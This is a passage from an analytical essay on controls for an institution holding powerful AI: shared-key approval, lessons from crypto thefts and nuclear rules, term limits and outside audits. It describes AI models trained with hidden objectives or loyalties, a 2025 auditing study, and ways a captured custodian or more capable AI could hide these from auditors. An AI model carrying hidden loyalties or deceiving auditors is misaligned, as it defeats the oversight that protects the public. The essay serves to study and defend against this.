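Requiring several parties to approve each use can protect against both. If each of the nine founders in Forethought's Intelsat plan had an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least six were compromised, enough to decrypt the model, would be about 1 in 16,000. Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, though, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. An insider at the datacenter might be able to copy the decrypted weights then.

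Cryptocurrency thefts are a good test of shared keys, since the thieves were skilled and large sums were at stake. In two such thefts the cryptography worked, but the keys were less independent than they appeared. In 2022 hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $620 million from the Ronin network, which needed five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. One company held four of the keys and still had permission to sign on behalf of a fifth holder. In 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion even though several people had to approve the transfer. The hackers had altered the software that the approvers used, so the transfer looked routine to all of them.

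The record with nuclear weapons is more encouraging. The US requires at least two people for any task that gives access to a nuclear weapon, and nobody is known to have set one off without authority. In 2007, however, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country by mistake, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. Several people in turn had skipped an inspection that would have revealed the warheads.

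The two-person rule also doesn't restrain the president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The rule is therefore good evidence only that shared control can stop a rogue subordinate, whereas a custodian would also need protection from the lawful head of its own organization.

### Limited mandates and outside audits

A legislature could limit what a custodian may do and set a date on which its powers expire, but a powerful institution might not obey. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the first post on a new OpenAI blog, begins with James Madison's question about whether written limits, or "parchment barriers," are enough to hold back power. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. It still expects them to help, because some can't be removed without another party's consent, and because many people would seize power only if an easy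 opportunity arose.

Presidential term limits give some idea of how often such barriers hold. In a study published in 2020, the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues examined leaders around the world who had reached the end of their permitted terms since 2000. About a third tried to stay on, and roughly two-thirds of those succeeded, so the limits failed in more than one in five cases. When attempts failed, it was usually because of popular resistance and rarely because of the courts. That is worrying for AI, because a loyal AI workforce could make mass refusal ineffective.

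An automatic expiry, like the one Buterin's weekly chip signatures would provide, may be stronger than a written one. But it would work only while the custodian could not make or modify its own chips.

Outside audits can reveal problems while there is still time to act. Forethought wants auditors to examine a model's internals, training data and development records for hidden loyalties. It also wants developers to store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone who checks the model later can detect tampering.

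There is some direct evidence that such audits can work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This supports Forethought's demand for deep access. But the auditors knew there was something to find, and nobody was using a more capable AI to conceal it.

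Auditors can miss serious violations when the institution under inspection decides what they see. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but missed a secret weapons program. A captured custodian could similarly give auditors full access to one model while using another.

Forethought proposes giving auditors access to the custodian's most capable AI as well, so that they can keep up with the people they are supposed to check. This would make hidden loyalties easier to detect, but it would also give thieves more places from which to steal the AI.
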